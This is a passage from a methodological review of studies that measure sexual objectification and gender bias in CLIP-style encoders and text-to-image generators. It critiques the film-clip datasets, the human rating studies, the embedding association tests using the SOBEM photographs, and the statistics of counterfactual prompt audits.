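The Hard Negative level is the best part of the scheme because it requires annotators to distinguish a swimsuit from an objectifying use of a swimsuit, which the skin ratio cannot do. Four experts first annotated the same two films and discussed their differences, and then two of them annotated each of the other ten. The dataset has 1,914 clips, of which 16% are Sure. Agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 or less is none, and it rose to 0.69 without the Not Sure clips. Trained experts with written examples therefore still disagreed a good deal, mostly about the scenes where a definition is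 most needed. When two annotators differed, the final dataset kept the higher level.

Sure clips had 2.6 concepts on average and Hard Negatives had 1.26. Tores and colleagues see this as evidence that objectification arises from a combination of elements, in line with Bernard's experiments. They may be right, but the annotators ticked concepts to explain their own ratings, so those who found a scene objectifying had a reason to look for more concepts.

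A larger problem for comparing women with men is that many of the thesaurus's examples mention only women, such as a woman in pink, a woman beside a dog, or an older woman in infantile clothes. A man in the same situation would not match the wording, so part of any gender gap would come from the thesaurus itself. An audit with counterfactual prompts would need to rewrite these entries so that they apply to anyone.

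The group's larger dataset, MObyGaze, covers 20 films and 43 hours, with two experts annotating each film. It adds speech and sound, which brings the number of concepts to 11. Tores and colleagues report 6,072 annotated segments, while a later project summary by Sassatelli and Wu gives 5,783. Agreement on the level of objectification was 0.74, but this used a different measure from the earlier 0.69, so it does not show an improvement. The 0.74 means that 74% of the distances between two experts' annotations of the same film were smaller than expected between annotations of unrelated films, which is a fairly weak test of agreement.

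Models learned the earlier dataset better than the later one. On ObyGaze12, the best model was X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video, with a small classifier on top. It scored an F1 of 0.82 when separating Sure clips from all negatives, after the researchers had removed the Not Sure clips. F1 combines the share of flagged clips that are correct with the share of objectifying clips that the model finds. The paper compares this score with 0.55 for random guessing. However, its baseline figures fit a version of F1 that averages the scores for both classes, weighted by class size. On that version, a model that answered "no" to every clip would score about 0.73, because 81% of the clips are negative. Another video model, ViViT, also scored 0.73. X-CLIP did learn something, but its margin over always answering "no" is much smaller than its margin over random guessing. The main test also appears to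 have used clips from the same film for both training and testing, so a model could raise its score by recognising a film's style.

For MObyGaze, the researchers tested only on films the model had not seen. On the same kind of question, X-CLIP scored at most 0.62, against 0.64 for always answering "no". On the easier task of separating Sure segments from Easy Negatives, accuracy was 62% to 64%, again just below the 66% for always answering "no". Accuracy slightly understates the models' performance. Given one objectifying and one innocuous segment, they gave the objectifying one the higher score 64% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tores and colleagues conclude that the task is within reach of current models. The results show a real signal, but it is too weak to justify using these models to score individual images.

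In ObyGaze12, X-CLIP's embeddings did worst at separating type of shot, look, posture and appearance, and clothing often misled the classifier. Posture and framing are central to several of the psychological accounts, so a CLIP-based judge may be weakest where objectification differs most from nudity. Sassatelli and Wu add that models which first detect named concepts and then reason from them do poorly on the film data, although this method works for identifying birds. A yellow beak is easier to detect than a meaningful look, and it is stronger evidence of a bird's species than a look is of objectification.

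### Asking people who use social media

Human ratings of generated images have some of the same problems. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how image generators depict beauty and also asked raters about sexualization. They wrote 1,496 prompts about a man, a woman or a non-binary person, using descriptions that GPT-4 had sorted into positive ("luminous eyes"), negative ("bloodshot eyes") and neutral. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model that Freepik trained on images marked safe for work. Each model drew every prompt twice, once directly and once from a longer description written by a language model, for a total of 5,984 images.

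Sixty women rated 1,200 of these images, with three raters per image. They lived in the UK, were mostly in their twenties and early thirties, and used visual social media daily. One of eight questions asked whether the image contained nudity or was sexualized, on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). Agreement on this question, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Raters agreed more about skin tone (0.765) and age (0.669). Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, so the paper is generous in calling the agreement high.

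About 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half of the scale, which the paper reports as 22% of the images containing explicit content. A rating of 4 out of 6 need not mean that an image is explicit. The question also combines nudity with sexualization, so the swimmer and an overtly seductive pose in a sweater could receive the same rating for different reasons. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two generators, despite F-Lite's safe training set.

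Gender and the tone of the prompt both affected the ratings, and the two interacted. Dinkar and colleagues report that images of women from neutral prompts were rated the least sexualized, and that images of men from positive prompts and of all three genders from negative prompts were rated significantly higher. They conclude that "ugly" traits lead the models to sexualize people regardless of gender. They also report that non-binary people in images from negative prompts looked younger.

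The direction of these findings is doubtful. According to the paper, the groups were compared using a function from the Python library statsmodels. That function subtracts the first group's average from the second's, but the written interpretation assumes the reverse. If the published table contains the function's unaltered output, women from neutral prompts were the most sexualized in these comparisons, and the finding about age is also reversed. One of the paper's stranger results also suggests that the signs were misread. Positive prompts about women reportedly produced the most "exaggeratedly ugly" images, but under the opposite sign they produced the least. Until someone checks the group averages, which would settle the question, the study supports an effect of gender and wording on the ratings but not a claim about which groups were rated worse. Even the largest differences were modest,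 at roughly 0.5 to 0.6 points on the six-point scale.

Dinkar and colleagues chose their raters on the principle that how sexualized an image appears depends on a person's lived experience. Women who often meet sexualized images of women online may notice cues that others overlook, and they belong to the group that such images affect. This is a good reason to ask them, and it fits accounts that place objectification partly in the viewer, but it also means that a score depends on the raters as well as the image. The study cannot show how much the raters' experience matters, because it recruited no comparison group. To find out, researchers would need to show the same images to men, older women and people from other countries, and report each group's ratings separately before averaging them. The raters also saw the prompt above each image, and words such as "overweight woman" could have influenced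 their ratings.

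## Embedding association tests of objectification in CLIP

An embedding association test (EAT) examines the model behind the finished pictures that raters and classifiers judge. It compares how closely CLIP places two groups of images to two sets of phrases. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) traces the method to a test for word embeddings that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. They based it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with words such as "pleasant". Wolfe and colleagues applied the image-and-text version to OpenAI's eight CLIP models and to OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open-source model trained on LAION data.

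### From cosines to an effect size

The test needs two groups of images, X and Y, and two sets of phrases, A and B. In Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment, X contains photographs of clothed women looking angry, and Y contains the same women looking angry in a bra. A contains phrases such as "angry woman", and B contains the same phrases without the emotion, such as "woman". Each image *w* gets an association score:

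$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

With these phrases, *s* is the amount by which the word "angry" brings a caption closer to the photograph. The effect size *d* then compares the two groups of images:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

By convention, a Cohen's *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between group means by the spread within each group. The EAT divides it by the spread of all the images together, which includes the gap between the groups. When the groups are the same size, the EAT effect size therefore can't exceed 2, and a value of 1.0 equals about 1.15 on Cohen's scale, while 1.6 equals about 2.7.

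A permutation test supplies the p-value. It pools the images, splits them into two new groups of the original sizes in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a larger gap than the real one:

$$p = \Pr_i\left[\,S(X_i,Y_i,A,B) > S(X,Y,A,B)\,\right]$$

Here *S* is the difference between the two groups' mean scores, and *i* runs over all the splits. The test is one-sided, so if *d* is negative and *p* is above 0.95, the association is significant in the opposite direction (*Global Voices, Local Biases*, 2023).

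Six photographs are enough to show the calculation (the cosines are invented):

| Photograph | Mean cosine with "angry" phrases | Mean cosine with plain phrases | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed 1 | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.020 |
| Clothed 2 | 0.255 | 0.241 | 0.014 |
| Clothed 3 | 0.248 | 0.240 | 0.008 |
| In a bra 1 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.010 |
| In a bra 2 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.004 |
| In a bra 3 | 0.236 | 0.238 | −0.002 |

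The clothed photographs average 0.014 and the others 0.004, a gap of 0.010. The standard deviation of all six scores is 0.007, so *d* is 0.010 / 0.007 ≈ 1.43. There are 20 ways to split six photographs into two groups of three. Only the split that swaps "Clothed 3" with "In a bra 1" gives a larger gap, so *p* is 1/20 = 0.05. Even this very large effect just misses the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 because there are so few photographs. With 20 photographs in each group, there are about 138 billion splits, so software usually draws a random sample of them.

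### Ten women, clothed and in a bra

The photographs came from *The Sexual OBjectification and EMotion database* (SOBEM), which psychologists at the University of Trento built for experiments on people (Ruzzante, Monachesi et al., 2021). They photographed ten white professional models from the waist up against the same white panel, first in a black jumper and then in a black bra. In each outfit, each model showed a neutral face, then anger, sadness and happiness at low and high intensity, once with her hair loose and once in a ponytail. This gave 280 photographs.

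The psychologists varied clothing and kept posture neutral, because posture is hard to standardise and could interfere with how people read the face. They then asked 134 people to rate how objectified the woman in each photograph was on a seven-point scale. Photographs of women in a bra averaged 4.68, and photographs of women in a jumper averaged 2.45.

Wolfe and colleagues compared 20 clothed and 20 partly clothed photographs for each emotion and intensity. They placed six phrases in five templates, such as "a photo of a [phrase]", to get 30 prompts per set. A positive *d* means the emotion lies closer to the clothed women. Asterisks mark *p* < 0.05.

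| Model | Anger, high | Anger, low | Sadness, high | Sadness, low | Happiness, high | Happiness, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.09* | 1.12* | 0.95* | 1.42* | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.26* | 1.09* | 0.51* | 0.69* | 0.68* | 0.44 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | −1.08* | −0.43 |
| RN50 | 0.70* | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.52* | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| RN101 | 1.11* | 0.78* | 0.96* | 0.68* | −0.29 | −0.14 |
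| RN50x4 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.06 | −0.13 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| RN50x16 | 1.26* | 0.84* | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| RN50x64 | 1.06* | 0.82* | 0.63* | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.32 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.37* | 1.24* | 1.61* | 1.50* | 1.26* | 0.82* |

Of the 54 results, 26 are significant in the predicted direction, compared with about three expected by chance. The effect is clearest for anger. Wolfe and colleagues count six models with large effects at both intensities, although RN101's effect size of 0.78 falls just short of their cutoff for a large effect.

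The models differ widely, however. ViT-L/14, whose text encoder early versions of Stable Diffusion use, shows no significant effect for anger or sadness and a large reversed effect for strong happiness. OpenCLIP has the largest effect in every column. It has the same image architecture as OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which shows almost no effect for happiness, so the difference probably comes from the training data or another part of training.

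Wolfe and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on happiness. Happy photographs may be so common online that happiness is CLIP's default, so the word "happy" adds little. The word may also describe the viewer's pleasure rather than the woman's mood. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and the experiment doesn't test either.

The photographs also show only ten women, each appearing twice in each clothing condition. The permutation test treats all 40 photographs as interchangeable. A better test would swap the clothing labels only within each woman's own photographs and treat ten as the sample size for any claim about women in general. The sample is also too small to interpret the null results with confidence. Every positive effect of 0.51 or more in the table is significant and none of 0.49 or less is, so a model without an asterisk could still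 have a moderate bias.

The ratings from Ruzzante and colleagues help to rule out the explanation that the women acted less angry in a bra. Raters saw about as much anger in the high-intensity photographs when the woman wore the bra (4.78) as when she wore the jumper (4.73). But the ratings also make it harder to say that CLIP copies a human bias. For mild sadness, people saw more emotion in the partly clothed women (4.55 against 3.96), the opposite of the ViT-B/32 result (*d* = 1.42). This may be because the raters had to judge the emotion directly, which drew their attention to the face, whereas CLIP's embedding represents the whole picture.

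### Saliency maps and captions

Wolfe and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to estimate which regions of each photograph most affected its cosine similarity to a prompt such as "a photo of a happy person". The averaged maps highlighted only the face for clothed women, but both the face and the chest for women in a bra. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP uses women's bodies to detect emotion. The maps are consistent with that conclusion, but the chest is also the area that changed between the two sets of photographs, from a plain black jumper to a bra against bare skin.

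The second experiment tested whether the difference also appears in an application that uses CLIP. Antarctic Captions is a captioning system that finds phrases close to an image's CLIP embedding, passes them to a language model to write captions, and uses CLIP again to rank the results. Wolfe and colleagues generated 1,000 captions for each SOBEM photograph with ViT-B/32. That should make 280,000 captions, although the paper reports 28,000. They looked up the meaning of the 807 words that occurred at least 100 times and counted those that described the intended emotion, such as "scowling" or "crying".

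Captions included emotion words less than half as often for the women in a bra. When those women looked angry, fewer than one caption in 1,000 included words for anger. Some captions also described an imagined viewer, as in "A woman that models for men in a bra on a floor."

Words for happiness also appeared less often in the captions when the women wore a bra, but in the EAT, ViT-B/32's effect sizes for happiness were only about 0.2. Part of this might have a simpler explanation. A caption has room for only a few details, and a bra is unusual in a portrait, so the caption may mention it instead of the facial expression. Similarly, because CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, another prominent feature in a photograph may leave less of the embedding to represent the woman's mood.

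A useful control would be photographs of the same women in the jumper with a conspicuous but nonsexual object, such as a trumpet. If the association with "angry" weakened as much in those images, the bra would be a distraction like any other conspicuous object. The practical harm might still be much the same, because a blind user who relies on the caption would learn what the woman is wearing but not that she is crying.

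### The missing men

SOBEM contains no men, so the first two experiments compare clothed women with partly clothed women. They show an effect of undress within one sex. To show that CLIP treats women differently, a test would have to compare the size of that effect in women and men:

$$(\bar{s}_{\text{clothed women}} - \bar{s}_{\text{undressed women}}) - (\bar{s}_{\text{clothed men}} - \bar{s}_{\text{undressed men}})$$

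This difference would be zero if shirtless men lost as much association with anger as women in a bra do. CLIP might still objectify partly undressed people, but it would do so equally for men and women.

Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge the gap, but say the lack of a male database reflects how much researchers study objectification as something that happens to women. They also cite evidence that it happens mainly to women, including their own experiment in which image generators sexualized girls far more often than boys. This is a good reason to study women first, but it doesn't fill the gap in the emotion experiment, because a model could sexualize women more often and still be worse at recognizing a man's anger when he is shirtless.

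Research on people already provides part of the missing comparison. For *Assessing neural responses towards objectified human targets and objects to identify processes*, psychologists collected pictures of 21 women and 20 men, each shown both in swimwear or underwear and fully clothed. They avoided extreme facial expressions, so the pictures could not be used to repeat the anger test, but they could be used with phrases about thinking or having a personality. Those phrases fit the research on denied mental states at least as well as anger does.

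All ten models photographed for SOBEM are white, as were 112 of the 134 people who rated them. Wolfe and colleagues expect the bias to be stronger for women of color, but they cannot test this with the SOBEM photographs.

### Women and men at work

The third experiment compares images of women and men. It builds on a study by Marini and Banaji, who found that people associate science with men and sex with women. For each of three professions, Wolfe and colleagues collected 20 photographs of women and 20 of men through image searches such as "female CEO". They excluded suggestive pictures, famous people, and images with watermarks or more than one person. Set A contained sexual phrases, such as "person to kiss" and "person to undress", and set B contained job titles.

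| Job titles in set B | Models with a significant effect | Range of *d* | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 8 of 9 | 0.32 to 1.20 | 0.68* |
| Medicine | 7 of 9 | 0.18 to 1.11 | 1.11* |
| Science | 3 of 9 | −0.07 to 0.65 | −0.07 |

ViT-L/14 showed almost no bias against the women in a bra for anger and sadness, but it had the largest effect of any model for medicine. OpenCLIP had the largest effect in every column of the emotion test but in no column of this one. A ranking of models by objectification bias would therefore depend on which test the auditor chose.

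Wolfe and colleagues interpret the positive effects as an association of professional women with sex. The effects could also arise without sexual bias, because *s* is the difference between two cosines. Suppose women's and men's photographs both have a mean cosine of 0.15 with the sexual phrases, while the women's have 0.22 with "CEO" and its synonyms and the men's have 0.25. The scores are then −0.07 for women and −0.10 for men, which gives a positive *d* even though the model only has a stereotype about who runs companies. The four mean cosines would show which interpretation is correct, but the published results contain only *d*. A later revision of the test, ML-EAT, by Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), measures bias at several levels and should make such cases easier to spot.

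Photographs of women and men from an image search also differ in more than gender. The women may be younger, smile more or stand in different offices, and CLIP's embedding includes these differences. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, measured this problem in four standard collections of photographs. They trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from only a list of the objects in the picture, and it was right 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

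They then searched gender-balanced sets of these photographs with neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", and measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from an even split between women and men. They repeated the measurement after blacking out 10% to 30% of the objects or blurring the backgrounds. The models included SigLIP, Google's newer alternative to CLIP, which learns to judge each image-caption pair separately.

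| Model | Change in bias score, objects hidden | Change in bias score, background blurred |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12% to 25% | 5% to 51% |
| SigLIP ViT-S/14 | 3% to 12% | 9% to 28% |

The ranking of models by bias also changed. For the prompt "a photo of an unkind person", a slight blur replaced nine of SigLIP's top ten pictures. Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests reflect image features unrelated to gender rather than gender bias. That conclusion is too strong for CLIP and its relatives, because most of the changes were below 25% and so left most of the measured bias in place. Setting can also be part of the bias, if photographers or editors consistently place women in certain surroundings. Still, the professions experiment would benefit from their recommendation to report how much each bias score changes when images are altered in ways unrelated to gender. For the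 CEOs, that would mean repeating the test with blurred offices and with photographs cropped to the face.

### What a large *d* can hide

The effect size *d* doesn't show how big the difference in cosines is. If every score in the worked example were ten times smaller, the gap would fall from 0.010 to 0.001, but *d* would stay at 1.43 and *p* at 0.05. *The SAME score* (2022) states that, in general, *d* grows as the scores within each group become more alike. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), an earlier paper with the same theorems, states that the raw gap between the groups does not determine the size of *d*.

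Wolfe and colleagues respond to the suspicion that the differences are too small to matter by noting that CLIP uses these same cosines to classify images, so a gap between them affects what the model does. That argument depends on the size of the gap, which *d* doesn't measure. CLIP divides its cosines by a temperature, which its developers kept from falling below 0.01. At that value, a gap of 0.010 multiplies the odds that CLIP will choose "angry woman" over "woman" by about 2.7, while a gap of 0.001 multiplies them by only 1.1. Both cases can have the same *d*, and the published tables don't show which one applies.

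An association test can also miss a bias that exists. *The SAME score* describes a case in which "secretary" and "engineer" lean equally towards the same pronoun, "he" or "she". The test returns zero because it measures only whether the two words differ. Similarly, if CLIP placed all women equally far from "angry", whatever they wore, the SOBEM test would find no bias.

Results also depend on the phrases. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that the choice of gendered words alone can make a target word look biased towards women or towards men. It also shows that comparing one item with one other almost always gives a *d* of 2 or −2, whatever the items are. Wolfe and colleagues avoid that extreme by using 20 images in each group. Their 30 prompts have limited variety because they combine six near-synonyms with five templates.

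*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises the averaging. The test reduces all the phrases to one mean per image before it calculates anything else, which discards the variation between phrases. In 10,000 simulations with no bias, effect sizes that would normally count as large were not unusual. This is less of a threat to the SOBEM results, because with 20 independent images in each group, chance would produce a *d* of 0.8 or more only about once in 200 tests. However, the photographs are not fully independent, and the p-value accounts only for the choice of images, not for whether "furious woman" would produce the same result as "angry woman". Reporting the gap for each phrase separately would show how much the result varies with the phrase, without extra work.

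*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* addresses a different weakness. Embeddings often crowd into a few directions, which distorts every cosine similarity between them. The paper proposes rescaling the embeddings before the test so that they vary equally in all directions.

### Later models and partial replications

Nobody seems to have repeated the SOBEM experiments on newer encoders. The closest later work measures gender bias more broadly. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four CLIP models on FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photographs balanced by gender and race. For each caption, their score is the difference between its mean cosine similarity with one group and with everyone else, divided by the standard deviation. The score uses no second set of phrases, so it avoids the ambiguity in the professions test.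 The close-up photographs also exclude most clothing and background, though make-up, hair and expression remain visible.

The most gender-biased model was again an OpenCLIP model, this time a larger one trained on LAION-2B. This agrees with the emotion results, and *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also links an encoder's bias to its training data.

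Hamidieh and colleagues' findings are weaker evidence of a specifically sexual bias. Their 374 words include "hypersexual", in a category of words about how the media portray people. The word in that category that OpenCLIP associated most strongly with women was "sassy", at 0.71, so "hypersexual" scored no higher. However, images of faces alone may be poorly suited to detecting a bias about bodies.

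Other recent papers cite Wolfe and colleagues as evidence of bias without repeating their tests. For example, *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly CLIP's search results represent different groups. A model could do well on that measure and still describe a crying woman by her underwear. SOBEM is free for researchers, so they could run its photographs through SigLIP to find out whether the emotion effect persists.

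## Prompting a generator and comparing women with men

An embedding test can't show what a generator will draw. To find that out, an auditor asks the generator for pictures of women and men in otherwise identical words and counts how many come out sexualized. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write neutral prompts in counterfactual pairs, such as "a photo of a woman waiting for a bus" and "a photo of a man waiting for a bus". Neither asks for anything sexual, and they differ only in gender.
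2. Generate many images from each prompt with different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the noise from which the generator starts.
3. Score every image with a classifier or with raters who don't see the prompt.
4. Subtract the men's rate from the women's to get the gender gap.

### Naming gender or leaving it open

Luccioni and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work", filling in "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or "person". When the prompt specifies a gender, the auditor knows which group each image belongs to. With "person", the gender shown depends heavily on the product and the wording. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) sent four such prompts to two commercial generators, 400 times each, using the versions available in late January 2026. DeepFace software then estimated the gender of each face.

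| Prompt (plus "photorealistic") | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| a person | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| an individual | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| someone | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Balestrio did not score sexualization, but these proportions would distort a simple count of sexualized images. If Gemini sexualized 5% of the women it drew and 5% of the men, its 1,600 images would include about 75 sexualized women and 5 sexualized men. The count describes what users see, but comparing the rates within each gender shows whether the model treats women and men differently.

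When prompts don't specify a gender, the audit also depends on software that guesses it. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepFace on faces that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from prompts that did specify one. When the prompt gave no other trait, DeepFace correctly classified almost all the men but only 51% of the women. It correctly classified 69% of "happy" women and 11% of "unhappy" ones. If such software recognises glamorous women more reliably than plain ones, it will misclassify more plain women as men, which raises the women's sexualization rate and lowers the men's. Some of the "men" in GPT's results may also be women, although the error rate for Stable Diffusion's faces may not apply to GPT's.

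Naming gender in the prompt also has drawbacks. Many users just write "a doctor", and the word "woman" may steer the model towards pictures whose captions explicitly mention gender.

### Asking for a face or a full body

Luccioni and colleagues tried several openings for their prompts, including "Close up of", and kept "Photo portrait of" because it gave the most realistic results. In an audit of sexualization, the opening also determines how much of the body appears. A close-up leaves little room for bare skin, so the rates of sexualized images for women and men, and the gap between them, would probably be near zero. A full-length photo shows the whole body, which the generator can depict clothed or undressed.

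If the prompt doesn't specify framing, the generator may frame women and men differently. Weinmann and colleagues used the prompt "color portrait photograph of a" followed by "man" or "woman" with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. Across the three generators, men's faces took up more of the figure than women's, in line with the face-ism effect in published photographs. An auditor should leave framing unspecified if they consider it part of the bias, but fix it in the prompt if they want to know whether a model shows women in less clothing than men at the same camera distance.

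Weinmann and colleagues also replaced 59 Midjourney images in which the face was missing or partly hidden. That makes sense in a study that measures faces, but an audit of objectification should keep such images.

### Rewritten prompts and blocked images

A commercial product may rewrite an auditor's prompt before it reaches the image model. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL·E 3 drew more women than men in most of their tests, the opposite of what they expected. They noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts and suggest this as a possible explanation. Rewriting could also add a summer dress to the woman waiting for a bus and a briefcase to the man. The gap between women and men would still describe the product, but it would no longer isolate the image model's response to one changed word. Auditors can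 save the rewritten prompts where a service returns them, or run an open model themselves.

Safety filters create missing data. If a filter blocks 10 of 100 images of women and a classifier flags 10 of the remaining 90 as sexualized, the sexualization rate is 11% excluding the blocked images, but 20% if all the blocked images were sexualized too. Excluding them could also hide part of the gender gap. Balestrio summarizes earlier tests of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which found that moderation was stricter for sexual and female-specific content than for violent or male-specific content. An audit should therefore report refusals and blocked images separately for women and men.

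### How precise the gap is

Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 100 images of women and 8 of 100 images of men. The gap is 12 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{100}} \approx 0.12 \pm 0.095$$

or about 2.5 to 21.5 points. A gap of zero is therefore unlikely, but the true gap could be small or very large. The interval covers only the luck of which images the generator happened to draw. It doesn't cover classifier error, which may differ between women and men.

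Using the same 100 seeds for both genders can make the estimate more precise. Each image of a woman is then paired with an image of a man that started from the same noise, and the two often share a composition. Suppose both images are flagged for 5 seeds, only the woman's for 15, and only the man's for 3. The rates are still 20% and 8%, but a paired calculation narrows the interval to about 4 to 20 points. Different random seeds for each group are also valid, and sometimes they are the only option because a commercial service doesn't let users set seeds. A single fixed seed is a poor choice because every result would depend on one pattern of noise.

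Most audits use several prompts, and images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The correction is the one for Lensa avatars from the same retrained copy. With 20 prompts, 50 images per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size for each gender is

$$\frac{20 \times 50}{1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.1} = \frac{1000}{5.9} \approx 170$$

If the rates are again 20% and 8%, treating all 1,000 images per gender as independent gives an interval of 9 to 15 points for the difference. Using the effective size of 170 gives about 5 to 19 points. Generating more images from the same prompts hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 200. Spreading the same 1,000 images over 100 prompts would raise the effective size to about 530.

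This correction can be too cautious for counterfactual prompts. A beach prompt may raise the rate for both women and men, and that shared effect disappears when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. It is better to calculate the gap for each of the 20 prompt pairs and base the interval on how much those gaps vary.

Balestrio's results for GPT are severely clustered by prompt, with a within-prompt correlation of about 0.45, estimated from the four percentages in the table. The 1,600 images therefore provide about as much evidence about neutral wording in general as nine independent images would. The contrast between the two products is still convincing, because Gemini generated more women than GPT for every prompt.

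### Difference or ratio

An auditor can subtract the two rates or divide them, and the choice can reverse a ranking. These three generators are invented:

| Generator | Women | Men | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 8% | 12 points | 2.5 |
| B | 2% | 0.4% | 1.6 points | 5 |
| C | 60% | 48% | 12 points | 1.25 |

B has the smallest gap by difference and the largest by ratio. The difference gives the number of additional sexualized images per hundred, so it is more useful for judging users' exposure. The ratio shows how strongly gender affects the chance of a sexualized image, even when such images are rare. However, it becomes unstable when the men's rate is close to zero, and it is undefined if the classifier flags no men. In the example with 100 images per gender, the ratio of 2.5 has a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 5.4.

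In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that when they used a reward model called PickScore to steer generators, the NSFW rate rose by an average of 19 points for women and 7 for men. The difference is 12 points and the ratio is 2.7. From the ratio alone, a reader could not tell whether the increase for women affected one image in five or one in five hundred.

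### Completing a cropped portrait

A precursor of these audits used no text. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, studied iGPT, which generates an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model generates text word by word. They cropped portraits of five female-looking and five male-looking artificial faces below the neck and had iGPT complete each one eight times.

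Of the 40 completions for female faces, 21 (52.5%) showed a bikini or low-cut top. Of the 40 for male faces, 3 (7.5%) showed a bare chest or low-cut top, and 17 (42.5%) showed suits or other career clothing. The 45-point gap is still distinguishable from zero after correcting for clustering. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between completions of the same face, the 95% interval is about 18 to 72 points.

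Five faces per gender are still very few. They may have differed in age, make-up or hairstyle as well as gender, and the pooled percentages don't show whether one or two faces produced most of the bikinis. Steed and Caliskan reasonably call the experiment a qualitative case study. It is useful mainly because iGPT learned from 1.2 million ImageNet pictures without captions or labels, which shows that a model can learn to complete women's bodies in sexualized ways from images alone. Correcting a generator's text encoder might therefore not be enough.

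### Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5

Doh and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using the template "Front photo of a [attribute] [race] [gender]". The prompts covered three races and two genders. Each prompt used either no attribute, as a baseline, or one attribute from five pairs, such as happy and unhappy or intelligent and unintelligent. Each version produced 200 images for each of the 66 combinations, for a total of 13,200 images per version.

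Doh and colleagues mostly analyze faces cropped from these pictures. In the uncropped images, they found that women more often had bare necks and shoulders or visible cleavage than men did, whatever the attribute and in both versions. An NSFW detector also flagged images of women more often, though they warn that such detectors may themselves be biased against women. Their visual inspection avoids that problem, but it was not a blind count with a written rule, and bare shoulders are also common in ordinary portraits of women. The study is therefore good evidence that the images of women show more skin, but weaker evidence that they are more sexualized.

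The pattern persisted even though, according to documentation that Doh and colleagues cite, the developers of the newer model used NSFW classifiers to curate its training data. Removing explicit pictures may do little about ordinary ones that show women in more revealing clothes than men. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of curation, because the two versions also differ in architecture and captions, and version 2.1 also had filtered training data.

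The attributes changed more in the images than the traits they named. In version 3.5, "unhappy" women looked sad, but they also looked older and less groomed and wore no make-up. An auditor who found fewer sexualized images under "unhappy" could not attribute the drop to mood alone.

Even when the prompt named no attribute, version 3.5 drew women who resembled its "attractive" images more than its "unattractive" ones, according to CLIP embeddings, while its images of men showed no such shift. The shifts for women were small, from 0.003 to 0.021 on a correlation scale, yet the reported p-values are below 10⁻¹⁶. They are this low partly because the test treats every pair of images as a separate observation, so two sets of 200 images yield 40,000 observations. Looking attractive is different from being sexualized, although the two may occur together in the training images.

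### Trans and other non-cisgender people

Comparing only "woman" and "man" leaves out people whom a generator may sexualize more than either. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) combined identity terms with ten templates to make 231 prompts. Five templates were plain, such as "A [identity] person", and five came from real image captions, including one about people at a corporate event. They generated four images per prompt with DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Six annotators labelled 984 of the images, noting among other things whether they showed actual or implied nudity of the torso or crotch.

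| Identity in the prompt | Images with nudity | Compared with prompts such as "a woman" or "a man" |
|---|---|---|
| Two-spirit (an Indigenous North American identity) | 14% | *p* = 0.009 |
| Trans | 12% | *p* = 0.016 |
| Explicitly cisgender | 8% | no test reported |

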